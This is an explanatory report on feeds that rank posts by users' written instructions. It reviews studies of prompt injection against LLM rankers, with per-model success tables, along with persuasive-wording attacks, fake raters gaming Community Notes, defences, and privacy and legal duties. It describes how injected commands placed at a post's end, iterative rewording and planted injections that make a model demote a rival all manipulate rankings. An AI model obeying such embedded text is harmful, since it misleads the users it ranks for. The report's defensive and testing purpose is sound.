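Qian and colleagues describe two kinds of attack on a ranker. A task-replacing attack tells the model to stop judging relevance and do something simpler that favours the attacker's document. A criterion-changing attack keeps the task but redefines relevance so that the document counts as the best match. They consider criterion-changing attacks the more practical threat because, unlike task-replacing ones, they work even if the attacker has no idea how the ranking question is posed.

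An attacker can also use software instead of commands, adjusting a text's wording until it ranks higher. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) added short, natural-sounding passages to product descriptions and had four small open models rank the products. An unaltered product should rank about 5.5th on average, but the altered ones averaged between 2.4th and 5.3rd, depending on the model and the type of product. The software needed access to a model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for a platform's private model, but Xing and colleagues report that wording tuned on one model also worked on others.

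### What happened when models compared documents

Qian and colleagues tested their two attacks on standard collections of web search questions and passages, using three ways of ranking by comparison. In pairwise ranking, the model picks the better of two passages; in setwise ranking, it picks the best of a small set; and in listwise ranking, it orders a whole list. In each test, they altered a passage that the model had not preferred and checked whether it now came first.

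*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with more models and got similar results. The table shows how often the altered passage won in these tests when the injected text was at its end. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, criterion changed | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, criterion changed | Listwise, criterion changed |
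|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61% | 38% | 56% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 8% | 87% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 95% | 90% | 96% | 97% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (size not public) | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion) | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | No valid answers |

Larger models were often easier to manipulate, probably because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. But the task-replacing attack succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, in 99.9% of pairwise tests, more often than against any larger Qwen3 model.

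Flan-T5 was far more resistant than the other models in the table. Attacks on the two Flan-T5 models that Yin and colleagues tried succeeded about 3% of the time in pairwise and setwise ranking. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the whole input in both directions before another part writes the answer. The other models are decoder-only and process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions makes a command at the end of a passage less influential, but they didn't test this explanation.

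Flan-T5's resistance to attacks may come with a weaker ability to follow instructions, which these feeds depend on. The model could not produce a properly formatted ranked list, with or without an attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) similarly found that apparent robustness accompanied a failure to follow detailed formatting instructions. Flan-T5 ranked search results nearly as well as the bigger models, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can apply a 170-word user instruction with priorities and exceptions.

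### From one successful attack to a damaged ranking

An attack may only replace one irrelevant document with another, so a high success rate doesn't show how bad the final list is. Yin and colleagues therefore also ran a complete search. Keyword software found 1,000 documents per question, and a language model reordered the best 100 by setwise ranking. The researchers injected text into every irrelevant document and scored the top ten results from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant documents come first.

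Under attack, the average score across the models fell from 0.66 to 0.29. Most of the rankers did worse than keyword search without a language model, which scored 0.51. Both Flan-T5 models kept their scores. Attack text did more damage at the end of a document than at the beginning in 14 of the 15 models. Attacks on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, succeeded more often than attacks on web passages but harmed the top ten results less, so success rates did not always predict the damage.

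DBpedia's entries average about 50 words, roughly the length of a Bluesky post. Yin and colleagues think short texts are more vulnerable because the injected text makes up a larger share of what the model reads. If so, social posts are more vulnerable than web pages, although character limits also restrict how much an attacker can write.

Yin and colleagues call their conditions unlikely in practice, since an attacker would have to know which documents are irrelevant and alter all of them. A much weaker attack could still matter in a feed. If 1% of 500 candidate posts carried manipulative text and 60% of those five posts reached the top, they would take three of the first ten places. If only 3% of the manipulative posts succeeded, about the rate for Flan-T5, about one top ten in seven would contain any. These figures are invented, since nobody has published the share of posts on any platform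 that carry such text.

The motive to manipulate a ranker already exists. According to *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), Microsoft reported in February 2026 that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to bias AI assistants' recommendations with instructions hidden in links.

### When the model scores one text at a time

Neither Qian and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested pointwise scoring, in which a model scores each post separately, as Bonsai and many other feed builders do. Their attacks are designed to make a post win a comparison with other posts, and pointwise scoring makes no such comparison. But a post can still be written to raise its own score. The best evidence on this comes from education and academic publishing, where models mark essays and review papers one by one.

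In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), essays with injected text gained an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale when graded with a simple, unprotected prompt. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The same proportional gain on Bonsai's 0-to-10 scale would be about 2.4 points, enough to move a post from "show less often" into the neutral band.

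Injected text changed reviews of scientific papers much less in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), raising the average rating across 1,441 papers by about 0.35, to 7.21. Repeating the text had little further effect. The average can hide larger changes, because papers that already score well have little room to rise. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) proposes counting how many of the papers that scored below 8 without the injected text reach 8 with it. This measure is more useful for a feed, where an attacker only needs a poorly matching post to cross the threshold.

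The gap in success rates between the essays and the papers suggests that the result depends on the model, the prompt and the length of the text, so a builder can't assume that either study's rate will apply to their own feed. No one seems to have published a test of injected text in a social feed that follows users' instructions.

### Newer models and persuasive claims

Paeng studied how models recommend products when one source contains an injection. The prompt held 40 documents about wireless earbuds. Four were about the target brand, and one of those four contained the injection. Paeng measured how often the target product appeared in the model's top two recommendations.

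| Model | Original documents | Injected command | Persuasive wording, no command |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

The command helped the product with GPT-4o mini, and its effect on three GPT-5 models was in the same direction. It backfired with Claude Sonnet and Opus. Paeng attributes this to safety training that makes these models treat the command as a violation and avoid recommending the product. They listed other brands instead, without refusing or warning anyone.

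The penalty also extended to unaltered documents. When Paeng combined the command with persuasive and much longer text, Opus left the product out of its top two in all 50 trials, although three of the brand's four documents were unaltered. When Paeng replaced the altered document with a review of another brand, the product still appeared 28% of the time. Someone might therefore be able to harm a competitor by planting a clumsy injection in material about it. On a social network, they might write posts about a rival musician and add text that the model will recognise as an attack.

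Persuasive wording without a command, such as invented rankings and emotional praise, raised the product's share with all four models, though the rises for GPT-4o mini and Opus could easily be due to chance. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found something similar with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the newer Claude Sonnet 5. Their software edited one of the web pages a model had retrieved, checked the resulting recommendations, and tried again up to 20 times. It got the chosen business to first place in 62 of 124 trials. Successful edits worked about 80% of the time when retried in fresh sessions. Plain statements that the business ranked first, and ready-made lists with it on top, were generally more effective than commands.

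Claims can therefore still mislead a model that recognises commands. This is harder to fix because the ranker has to read claims to rank posts. "The most reliable Arsenal news account" may be a lie, an honest opinion or a fan's joke, and the text alone may not show which. Caville and colleagues also started with pages the model had already retrieved. A post has to enter the candidate pool before it can be ranked, and they didn't test whether manipulative text makes that more or less likely.

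### Posts and campaigns that fit the instructions

Many people can influence an instructed feed without deceiving a model. Houghton (2026), in *Forget 'Subscribe'*, an article for the music site Hypebot, advises musicians to show fans how to add the artist's genre to their Instagram and TikTok preferences, and then to use exactly the same phrase in their captions, on screen, in their tags and in the first three seconds of speech. Houghton claims that being in a fan's preferences forces the recommendation engine to put the artist first. That claim is too strong, since Meta hasn't published how much weight it gives such preferences.

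A shoegaze band that calls its music shoegaze is being honest, and the clear caption helps the ranker show the band to fans who want to hear it. A label is a problem when it is false, as when a betting firm adds "Arsenal team news" to every advert. A label can also be true but misleading. For example, a political campaign could describe its videos as "uplifting community stories" because it expects many people to ask for uplifting content and few to ask for campaign videos.

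Such labels lose value as more people use them. Caville and colleagues cite a study suggesting that one provider's gains from optimising content for AI-generated answers may not last when several providers do it at once. If every band uses the same phrase, the ranker can't use it to choose between them. Small creators who don't know the phrase may still be at a disadvantage.

A campaign that tells followers what to request from their feeds can also affect which posts they see from other people. Suppose a candidate asks supporters to request "more news about rising crime". Supporters who choose to do so may not realise that the request will also bring posts from strangers who exaggerate crime figures. On Threads, the effect might outlast the request if supporters engage heavily with those posts.

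Manipulators can reach more people when many users copy the same instruction. Reposting a popular "Dear Algo" request can apply the same public wording to thousands of feeds. A spammer can read that wording, test different posts against a similar model, and publish the one that scores best. Private instructions in people's own words are harder to exploit, because a post tuned to one may score badly on another.

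Long instructions can also hide manipulation. If people start to share specifications like the one produced by Popowski and colleagues' interview, someone could write a "calm news" specification with a line favouring one outlet, and few people would read far enough to notice. No such case seems to be on record. A platform can reduce the risk by showing a short summary, with any named accounts or outlets listed first, before it applies a copied instruction, and by letting the copy expire. The summary would add a step to a feature that Threads designed to work with a single tap.

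### Raters who fake agreement

Bridging scores shift the target of manipulation from the model to the people who rate posts, because they reward approval from the other side and so give people a reason to fake it. In the earlier example of a street closure, a supporter's mockery scored 4 and a comparison of traffic counts scored 40, because so few opponents liked the mockery. If the mockery's author controlled 37 accounts that the system took for opponents, their likes would raise its score to 41, above the comparison. More likes from supporters would not raise it.

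In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) used historical data from X to measure this risk for its Community Notes. They found that a group of raters who vote strategically to look like people who usually disagree could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. A "not helpful" rating can sometimes increase a note's score, so an attacker's votes may look like opposition. The analysis covers only the core of the algorithm, without the protections around it, and Selvam and colleagues say that X has since deployed countermeasures.

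Manipulators can also bury a good note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the public code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down helpful notes from one political side and voted honestly on everything else. When they made up about 20% of raters, none of the targeted side's helpful notes were published, and the other side's notes were unaffected. In simulations where honest raters were polarized or rated mostly one side's notes, as few as 5% of raters could suppress nearly all of the targeted side's helpful notes.

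Community Notes filters out raters who often disagree with its verdicts. In the simulations, this worked well until about 12% of raters were marking down every helpful note they saw. Beyond that, these raters changed the verdicts, so they no longer disagreed with them often enough to be filtered out. These results depend on Truong and colleagues' assumptions about how people rate, and real groups may be less disciplined than simulated ones, but 5% of raters is not many people on a small network or a local subject.

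Indicator's *Inside a pro conservative influence operation on Community Notes* suggests that political groups may already be able to exploit this. It quotes Alexander Stewart, one of Truong's co-authors, as saying that X's algorithm is "bad at inferring people's bias". In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Oversight Board raised a similar concern with Meta, which funds the board to review its content decisions. The board found that community notes could improve discussion on Meta's platforms if they had safeguards against manipulation and enough scale and speed.

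A feed would be harder to protect than a system of notes because it has to rank a post within minutes. X can wait for more ratings before it publishes a note, and the average delay has been around 26 hours. Diverse Approval, the ranker that asked a language model what each party would like, doesn't depend on votes. But the model reads the post, so an attacker can attack it through the text instead of with fake accounts.

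### Keeping strangers' text away from the decision

Scoring posts one at a time is the simplest way to contain an injection. A manipulative post can raise its own score, but it can't lower the scores of other posts, and the model can't penalise the author's other posts for it. The essay results show that this limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Rating 2,000 posts separately also takes 2,000 requests to the model, while comparing them in groups of twenty takes 100. Separate scoring also rules out direct comparison, which may be the better way to choose between several posts that all fit the user's instructions.

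Builders can start to separate commands from content by marking where each post begins and ends and telling the model not to follow any instructions in between. The evidence that such wording works is weak. Paeng tried six defences in the prompt, including warnings, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, against a command that had backfired and lowered the ranking of the product it was meant to promote. None restored the product's ranking. These tests don't show how well the same wording would stop a command that succeeds in promoting a product. Qian and colleagues recommend changing the model instead, by giving it a protected channel for trusted instructions and training it on examples of attacks, but they tested neither idea.

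A stronger separation limits the model's role in ranking. In PILOT, ordinary software does the ranking, so a post could cause the model to assign a false topic label but could not rewrite the user's rules. The drawback is that labels don't capture everything people ask for.

Distilled scorers, the small models that imitate a large model's ratings, are also less vulnerable to commands in posts because they only turn text into numbers, but wording can still affect their scores. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write fluent sentences that raise a document's position. The sentences worked on several kinds of ranker, including ones that compare embeddings, as a distilled scorer does. Their software only had to submit queries and observe the rankings, which a feed user can also do, though more slowly.

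Builders also need to decide what happens when the model gives no usable answer. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes posts designed to make a model refuse its task or run out of space for the text. If a feed keeps every post it couldn't score, an attacker can get a political post past a "no politics" instruction by making the scorer fail. Hiding all such posts would enforce exclusions more reliably, but it would also hide posts that quote an injection to warn people. One compromise is to retry with the suspicious passage removed and, if that fails, use a simpler filter. Given the results of Paeng's tests, a ranker should avoid lowering an author's other posts because of one suspicious text.

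### Limiting what one post or account can gain

A higher control weight makes a feed follow its user's instructions more closely, but it also makes the feed depend more on the instruction score, which strangers can manipulate. Suppose the tout's advert has a predicted engagement of 0.05 and a match with "Arsenal news" that the tout has inflated to 1. An honest report on an Arsenal game has a predicted engagement of 0.40 and a match of 0.80. With a control weight of 1, the report leads by 1.20 to 1.05. The advert wins once the weight passes 1.75, and at 3 it leads by 3.05 to 2.80.

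A platform could limit the match score for accounts without an established record. With a limit of 0.7, the advert's total at a weight of 3 would fall to 2.15, well below the report's total. But the limit would also apply to a fan with a new account who writes an excellent match report, and helping users find such people is one of the best reasons to have instructions. A gentler rule is to allow each account only one or two places near the top. The tout can get round that by using more accounts, though each would have to get into the candidate pool separately.

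These limits don't help with exclusions, where the attacker wants to avoid a low score. For an instruction like "no politics", the feed could require each post to pass both the language model and a small classifier that doesn't take commands. An attacker would then need to fool both, but the feed would also hide more posts by mistake.

Account and network signals make it harder for an attacker to use extra accounts. A platform can check how old an account is, whether a group of accounts always likes the same posts, and whether a supposed opponent has ever behaved like one elsewhere. An attacker can't change these facts by rewriting a post. However, a genuine tenants' campaign can also look like a coordinated group, and strict checks favour people who joined early. If the platform uses a language model to judge accounts from their profiles and posts, an attacker can try to inject commands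 into those too.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) quantifies the trade-offs of a proposed rule for Community Notes. The rule caps the weight of each rating and publishes a note only if its support is at least as strong as that of several notes X has published before. The note must also still qualify if the system adds one hypothetical opposing rating of maximum strength. Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying it on 857,256 real notes, assuming that X would use it alongside its existing algorithm.

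| | X's algorithm | With Laprevotte's rule added |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted notes that one established account could suppress | 24.4% | 5.6% |
| Targeted notes that five accounts could promote | 4.0% | 17.7% |

The rule makes censorship harder and promotion easier, because a note now has two ways to get published. Laprevotte found that also requiring notes to still qualify after losing some support would narrow the gap, but fewer notes would appear, and later. The builder of a bridging feed faces the same choice between protecting good posts from suppression and keeping bad ones out. Keeping bad posts out probably matters more for a feed, because a good post that misses the top ten can still reach people in other ways, while people will see a scam that is promoted into it.

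### Repeating the tests as models and attackers change

A defence may stop working when the platform updates its model. The same injected command promoted a product with GPT models and demoted it with two Claude models, so switching suppliers could reverse the effect. A builder should therefore test each new model before using it and keep testing it afterwards.

A useful way to test the ranker is to take real posts that fit an instruction poorly, add manipulative text to copies of them, and score both versions outside the live feed. The main result is the share of altered copies that score high enough to reach the top ten. The tests should include short posts, manipulative text at the end of a post, and confident false claims as well as commands, since those worked well in the studies above. They should also measure whether an altered post causes unaltered posts about the same subject to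 rank lower.

Fixed tests soon become too easy. Caville and colleagues' software succeeded partly because it saw each result and tried again, and real attackers can do the same by watching where their posts appear. The tester also needs to be able to see each result and try again, with a set number of attempts so that results from different months can be compared. Each attempt costs money because the model has to produce new ratings. A small developer could test a few hundred posts whenever the model or prompt changes, while a large platform can afford to run such tests every day.

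To detect coordinated raters, Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of notes published from one side. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that got published dropped from about 20% to 1% as the attack grew. Feed operators could watch for a similar fall in one side's posts near the top. This check depends on how accurately the system identifies who is on which side, and in the same simulations Community Notes often got this wrong. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend checking the political leaning of notes independently of the algorithm.

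## Choosing who runs the ranker, what it refuses and who reads the instructions

Even a platform that blocks every injected command and fake account can serve its users badly. Whoever runs the ranker decides how closely to follow an instruction, when to refuse one, and how else to use its text. On most apps the platform makes all these decisions. An independent provider could make them instead, as the developers of Bluesky's custom feeds do, or a software agent could find and rank posts for one person.

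| Who runs the ranker | Who pays | Data it needs | Reason to follow an instruction | Reason to dilute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | Mostly advertisers | Posts, follows and behaviour, all of which it already has | People who get what they ask for may stay longer | Some requests reduce viewing or advertising |
| An independent provider | Subscribers, donors or sponsors | Posts from a network that outsiders can read | Users can switch to another feed | A sponsor's wishes, or the provider's own cause |
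| A personal agent | The user | Posts from every site the user cares about, and the user's wishes | It has no other client | Its supplier may have other business interests |

### Who pays for the ranking

Platforms say that user control is good for them. Mosseri called it "in our best interest as a business" in a post that Bell quotes. On its help page for the custom feed, YouTube tells creators that videos people find there earn money as usual, and that it is monitoring the feature's effect on views, watch time and revenue. A request for guided meditations, YouTube's own example, may well add viewing time, but a request for fewer tempting videos at bedtime would reduce it. The feature would then look worse on those measures because it had done what the user wanted.

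Instagram's tool has two limits that happen to suit its owner. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that the tool returned "No results found" when its reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of, although it accepted "sponsored content". A request for posts from followed accounts produced the same message. These errors don't prove a commercial motive, because the tool may just compare each entry with a list of interests. Instagram is also working on allowing requests for particular people.

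An independent provider has no advertising to protect, but it has to pay for the language model. Suppose a feed scores 2,000 posts a day, and each prompt, including the user's instruction and the scoring directions, is 500 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that suppliers charge for, and this feed would use a million of them a day. At a hypothetical price of $0.10 per million, one user would cost $3 a month, and at $1 per million, $30. Few people would pay $30 a month to have their feed re-ranked. A large platform can spread the cost of labelling a post over millions of users, but a small provider can't.

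Nobody has settled who will pay to run the ranker. The team behind Attie had not decided whether to charge for it, according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*. The app was then open only to invited users, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). A provider that turns to sponsors will have some of the same reasons as a platform to weaken users' instructions.

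### An agent with one client

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* that language models remove the main reason for keeping rankers inside large platforms. A conventional ranker learns what a post is about, and who might like it, largely from the behaviour of many users. The platform has to record that behaviour, and bigger platforms have more data, so they rank better and attract more users. A language model can instead use the text of the post and what users say they want when asked. It doesn't automatically improve with each new user, so a small provider could compete.

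They prefer an agent that controls the whole process over a model that only scores posts inside a platform's pipeline. The agent would keep a description of the user's preferences, which the user could read and correct, and a record of what it had already shown. It would search social networks, blogs and mailing lists and combine the results in one feed. Someone with friends on Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon could then follow them all in one place and would lose little by leaving any of these networks.

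The weakest step in the argument is the claim that users or regulators could ban collecting behavioural data without making rankings worse. Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written profiles of users' tastes performed about as well as matrix factorization, which learns from behaviour. But a request covers few of a person's interests, which is why Carroll and colleagues kept predicted engagement in their formula. An agent could keep a record of behaviour on the user's own device, which would make the original proposal somewhat less simple but keep most of its privacy benefits.

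The first practical objection is that language models are less efficient than rankers that engineers have refined for two decades. Lazar and colleagues accept this, but expect the gap to close as computing gets cheaper. In 2025 they thought it plausible that the best models of that time would run on consumer devices within two years. For users who don't want to manage an agent at all, they say there is "no easy solution".

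Access to posts is a harder problem. Proposals for "middleware", independent rankers between a platform and its users, have largely stalled because platforms won't share behavioural data, citing competition and data protection law. An agent can do without that data, but it can't rank posts it can't read. Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, expected the major platforms to "undoubtedly restrict" agents from browsing on a user's behalf. Lazar and colleagues reply that regulators have the authority to ensure competition, although they note that the EU's interoperability rules for the largest companies cover messaging apps and not yet social networks. Finding posts to rank may also require a central index. Lazar and colleagues answer that small local models could do part of the search, and that a shared index would have less power than a platform if agents did the ranking.

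The third objection is that people would swap one powerful intermediary for another. Lazar and colleagues concede that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives and that an attacker could hijack an agent through prompt injection, but they consider the latter threat "not clearly worse than today's status quo". That seems too generous, because a hijacked agent could leak a detailed profile of its user or send messages in their name, while an injected post can usually do no more than move up an ordinary feed. An agent allowed to read and rank posts but not to send anything would avoid the worst of these harms.

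For someone building a feed now, an independent ranker on an open network looks more practical than a personal agent. It doesn't need a platform's permission, and users can leave if it serves them badly. But most people will encounter written instructions on a large platform.

### Requests a ranker should refuse

If a user asks for extreme dieting tips, a ranker that follows the instruction closely will search for them, put the best matches first and refill the feed the next day. Unlike a search engine, which stops after one page of results, the feed keeps showing these tips after the user has forgotten the request or come to regret it.

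According to Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026), users can't choose feed topics that violate its Community Standards. Teenagers don't see content that its 13+ protections exclude, whatever interests they pick. Instagram blocks searches for certain terms related to suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. For teenagers, it also blocks searches for words such as "alcohol" and "gore", and says it is working to catch misspellings.

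Blocking terms is not enough, because much of the danger comes from posts that break no rule. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for "meals under 300 calories, before-and-after photos and strict motivation". A platform may allow every post that matches, but a feed of nothing else could make the person more ill. To catch this, the system has to check the feed it has built as well as the wording of the request. It could limit the share of posts about weight in any week, as platforms already limit how many posts in a row come from one account.

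Blocking terms can also stop requests that should be allowed. "Nothing about self-harm" contains the same term as a request for self-harm material, so a crude filter would reject someone asking for protection. According to Hayes, Threads mainly rejects requests for *more* of something, which suggests that Meta has allowed for this. Extremist content needs a similar distinction. A journalist, or someone whose brother has joined a violent movement, may have good reason to read about that kind of movement. A ranker could show them news and analysis but leave out the movement's own recruiting posts.

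No one seems to have published a test that gave these tools harmful requests and counted what came through. The nearest evidence concerns older protections. In *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and university researchers tested 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged only eight to be fully effective. Meta disputed the findings. Labelling errors are another reason for doubt. When the Engadget reporter asked for snowboarding, the first clip labelled as snowboarding showed skiing. This is harmless in a sports feed, but a similar mistake could put a post that encourages fasting into a feed about healthy food.

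An independent provider can set its own rules, but it can only rank what the network still carries. If it uses a commercial language model, it is also limited by what that model refuses to do. A personal agent built on a freely available model might refuse nothing. Lazar and colleagues suggest that policy or technical protocols could forbid "pathological designs", but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce such a ban on a private computer.

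Whoever refuses an instruction should explain why. A user who sees "No results found" can't tell whether the topic is forbidden, missing from the available posts or beyond what the tool can do. Someone who asks for self-harm material should get an offer of help along with the refusal.

### What an instruction gives away

Written instructions can reveal more about a person than scrolling does. Someone who scrolls quickly past a post about miscarriage may be grieving, squeamish or in a hurry, but someone who writes "nothing about pregnancy loss" has probably had a miscarriage, fears one, or is close to someone who has had one. Exclusions are especially revealing because people often exclude what hurts them, and a list of someone's exclusions would be useful to a harasser or an abusive former partner.

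Followers, employers and strangers can all read a "Dear Algo" request. Anyone who reposts a request in order to use it also reveals something about themselves. "Your Algo" hides requests from other users, but not from Meta. For requests about health, sexuality, religion or politics, a builder should make the private route the default and warn anyone about to post publicly.

Teenagers may care most about whether their parents can see what they ask for. Parents who supervise an Instagram account can see the general topics that shape their child's recommendations, and Meta plans to notify some of them when the child adds an interest. Meta's examples are basketball, photography and musicals, but a notice about a topic connected with being gay could expose a teenager to a hostile parent. Meta also shows supervising parents the topics their child has asked its AI about in the past seven days. Its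 announcement about feed topics doesn't mention topics that a teenager asks to see less of.

Companies have been less clear about how they use the text themselves. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise posts and advertising in most regions. It says it doesn't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or trade union membership to show ads. That promise doesn't cover how it chooses posts, so a conversation about a miscarriage could in principle affect a feed.

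It is unclear whether a feed instruction counts as an interaction with AI. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* lists prompts, requested actions and feedback among the things Facebook's policy covers, and a sentence typed into Facebook's new chatbot prompt seems to be all three. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Instagram's revised policy also allows it to use such data to develop its AI and to share information with others, including law enforcement. PPC Land noted that Meta's launch announcement for Dear Algo left open whether requests affect advertising.

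YouTube keeps a custom feed private to the account. The feed ends when its prompt expires after 30 days without use, but YouTube doesn't say that it deletes the text. Videos watched in the feed can influence the main home page and also enter the ordinary watch history, so part of the private request remains in that history. For a separate group of AI features, mostly tools for making videos, YouTube stores prompts for up to 18 months, uses them to improve its machine learning and lets human reviewers read some of them after disconnecting them from the user's account. YouTube doesn't list the custom feed among these features, and the feed's help page doesn't mention advertising or training.

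On an open network, a user's instructions go to whoever built the feed. Bluesky warns that outside developers may have their own privacy practices. If the app is built on a commercial model, the user should also assume that the model's supplier receives the instructions.

### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal a person's political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, or that concern their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this includes data from which someone can infer such facts indirectly. Article 9 therefore very probably covers an instruction such as "Nothing about pregnancy loss".

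The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Typing a request for a different feed may not count as agreeing that a company can process data about the user's health, so a careful builder would ask for that consent separately. Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". A company might try to apply it to "Dear Algo" posts, which were available at launch in the United Kingdom, where the same rule applies. But in 2024 the Court held that a man's public statement about his sexual orientation didn't entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

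Under Article 5, a company must also collect data for a stated purpose, avoid incompatible uses and keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. The article doesn't set a limit in days, but a company that keeps the text of a three-day request for a year would need to explain why.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates the ranking itself. Articles 27 and 28 apply to online platforms, except those run by micro and small companies. Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to very large services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

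| Article | What it requires | What it means for written instructions | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Terms that explain the main ranking criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and users' options for changing them; if there are several options, a way to switch directly from the feed | The terms should describe an instruction box that changes the ranking | The control weight as a number, and how closely the ranker must follow a request |
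| 28 | Proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security; no ads based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor | A platform can't use a known minor's instructions to profile them for ads | Which requests to refuse |
| 34 | A yearly assessment of systemic risks, and another before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | The assessment must consider the recommender system, including effects on minors and mental health | Whether an instruction box is such a feature |
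| 35 | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks found | These may include testing and changing the ranker | Any particular test or pass mark |
| 38 | At least one option for each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Adding an instruction to a feed ranked by behaviour doesn't meet this duty | Whether a feed ranked only by an instruction uses profiling |

The last question depends on the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their preferences or interests. The system that Xu and colleagues describe at Meta meets this definition because it merges requests into a lasting profile. If a system instead looks up "dogs" as a search engine would, its builder can argue that it evaluates nobody.

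Article 26 of the DSA also bans targeting advertisements by profiling people using the sensitive data listed in the GDPR. Meta's promise about AI conversations covers nearly the same list.

In July 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on Article 28. They advise platforms to prioritise what minors explicitly say they want over signals from their behaviour. This favours written instructions, provided that the platform also keeps harmful material out.

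The DSA applies much less to the alternatives to platforms. Articles 27 and 28 don't cover small providers. An agent that runs on a user's own device and ranks posts only for that user doesn't distribute anything to the public, so it hardly fits the definition of an online platform. The GDPR would still apply to a company that processed the user's instructions on its servers.

### Feeds for minors in the United States

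New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed". Both define this broadly as a feed that selects or orders other users' posts using information associated with the user or their device, with listed exceptions. Adding an instruction to engagement ranking doesn't exempt the feed, because the ranker still uses the minor's past behaviour.

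A feed ranked only by an instruction is harder to classify. California's definition expressly includes information "provided by the user". It exempts search terms only if the platform doesn't persistently associate them with the user. The rule therefore doesn't cover a teenager's one-time search for "dogs", but it appears to cover a saved request for dogs. New York exempts the results of a specific search and some express requests, such as a request for posts from accounts the minor follows. Neither law mentions a general request such as "more dogs, less football".

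These laws could require a parent's permission for a feed that a teenager described in their own words, while the European guidelines encourage platforms to listen to such requests. A builder could reduce the conflict by deleting minors' instructions after each session, but teenagers would then have to ask for protection from distressing posts every time they opened the app.

New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and the office published its proposed rules in September 2025. That month, a federal appeals court rejected most of the challenge that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had brought against California's law. The duties in California's law at first covered only users a platform actually knew were minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor before showing them such a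 feed without a parent's consent.

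## Testing whether the feed follows its instructions

None of these laws sets a test of whether a ranker does what its users ask, and users can't judge this well by scrolling. Someone who writes "no politics" will notice a political post that gets through, but not a football report that the ranker removed because it mentioned a minister. They also don't know how much politics they would have seen that day without the instruction, so they can't tell whether the filter is working or there was just little political news.

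Users' feeling of control is also poor evidence that a feed follows their instructions. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match a setting, people often blamed themselves. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues tried to repeat the result with 762 Americans, who browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had a non-working slider that selected them at random, and others had no slider. The 2018 study had found that a non-working slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but in the new experiment the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

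A platform therefore can't count on a useless instruction box to please many people. But the few who used the slider that did not work felt slightly more in control, and the estimated effect was at least as large as for the working slider, so no one could have told from these users' impressions which slider worked.

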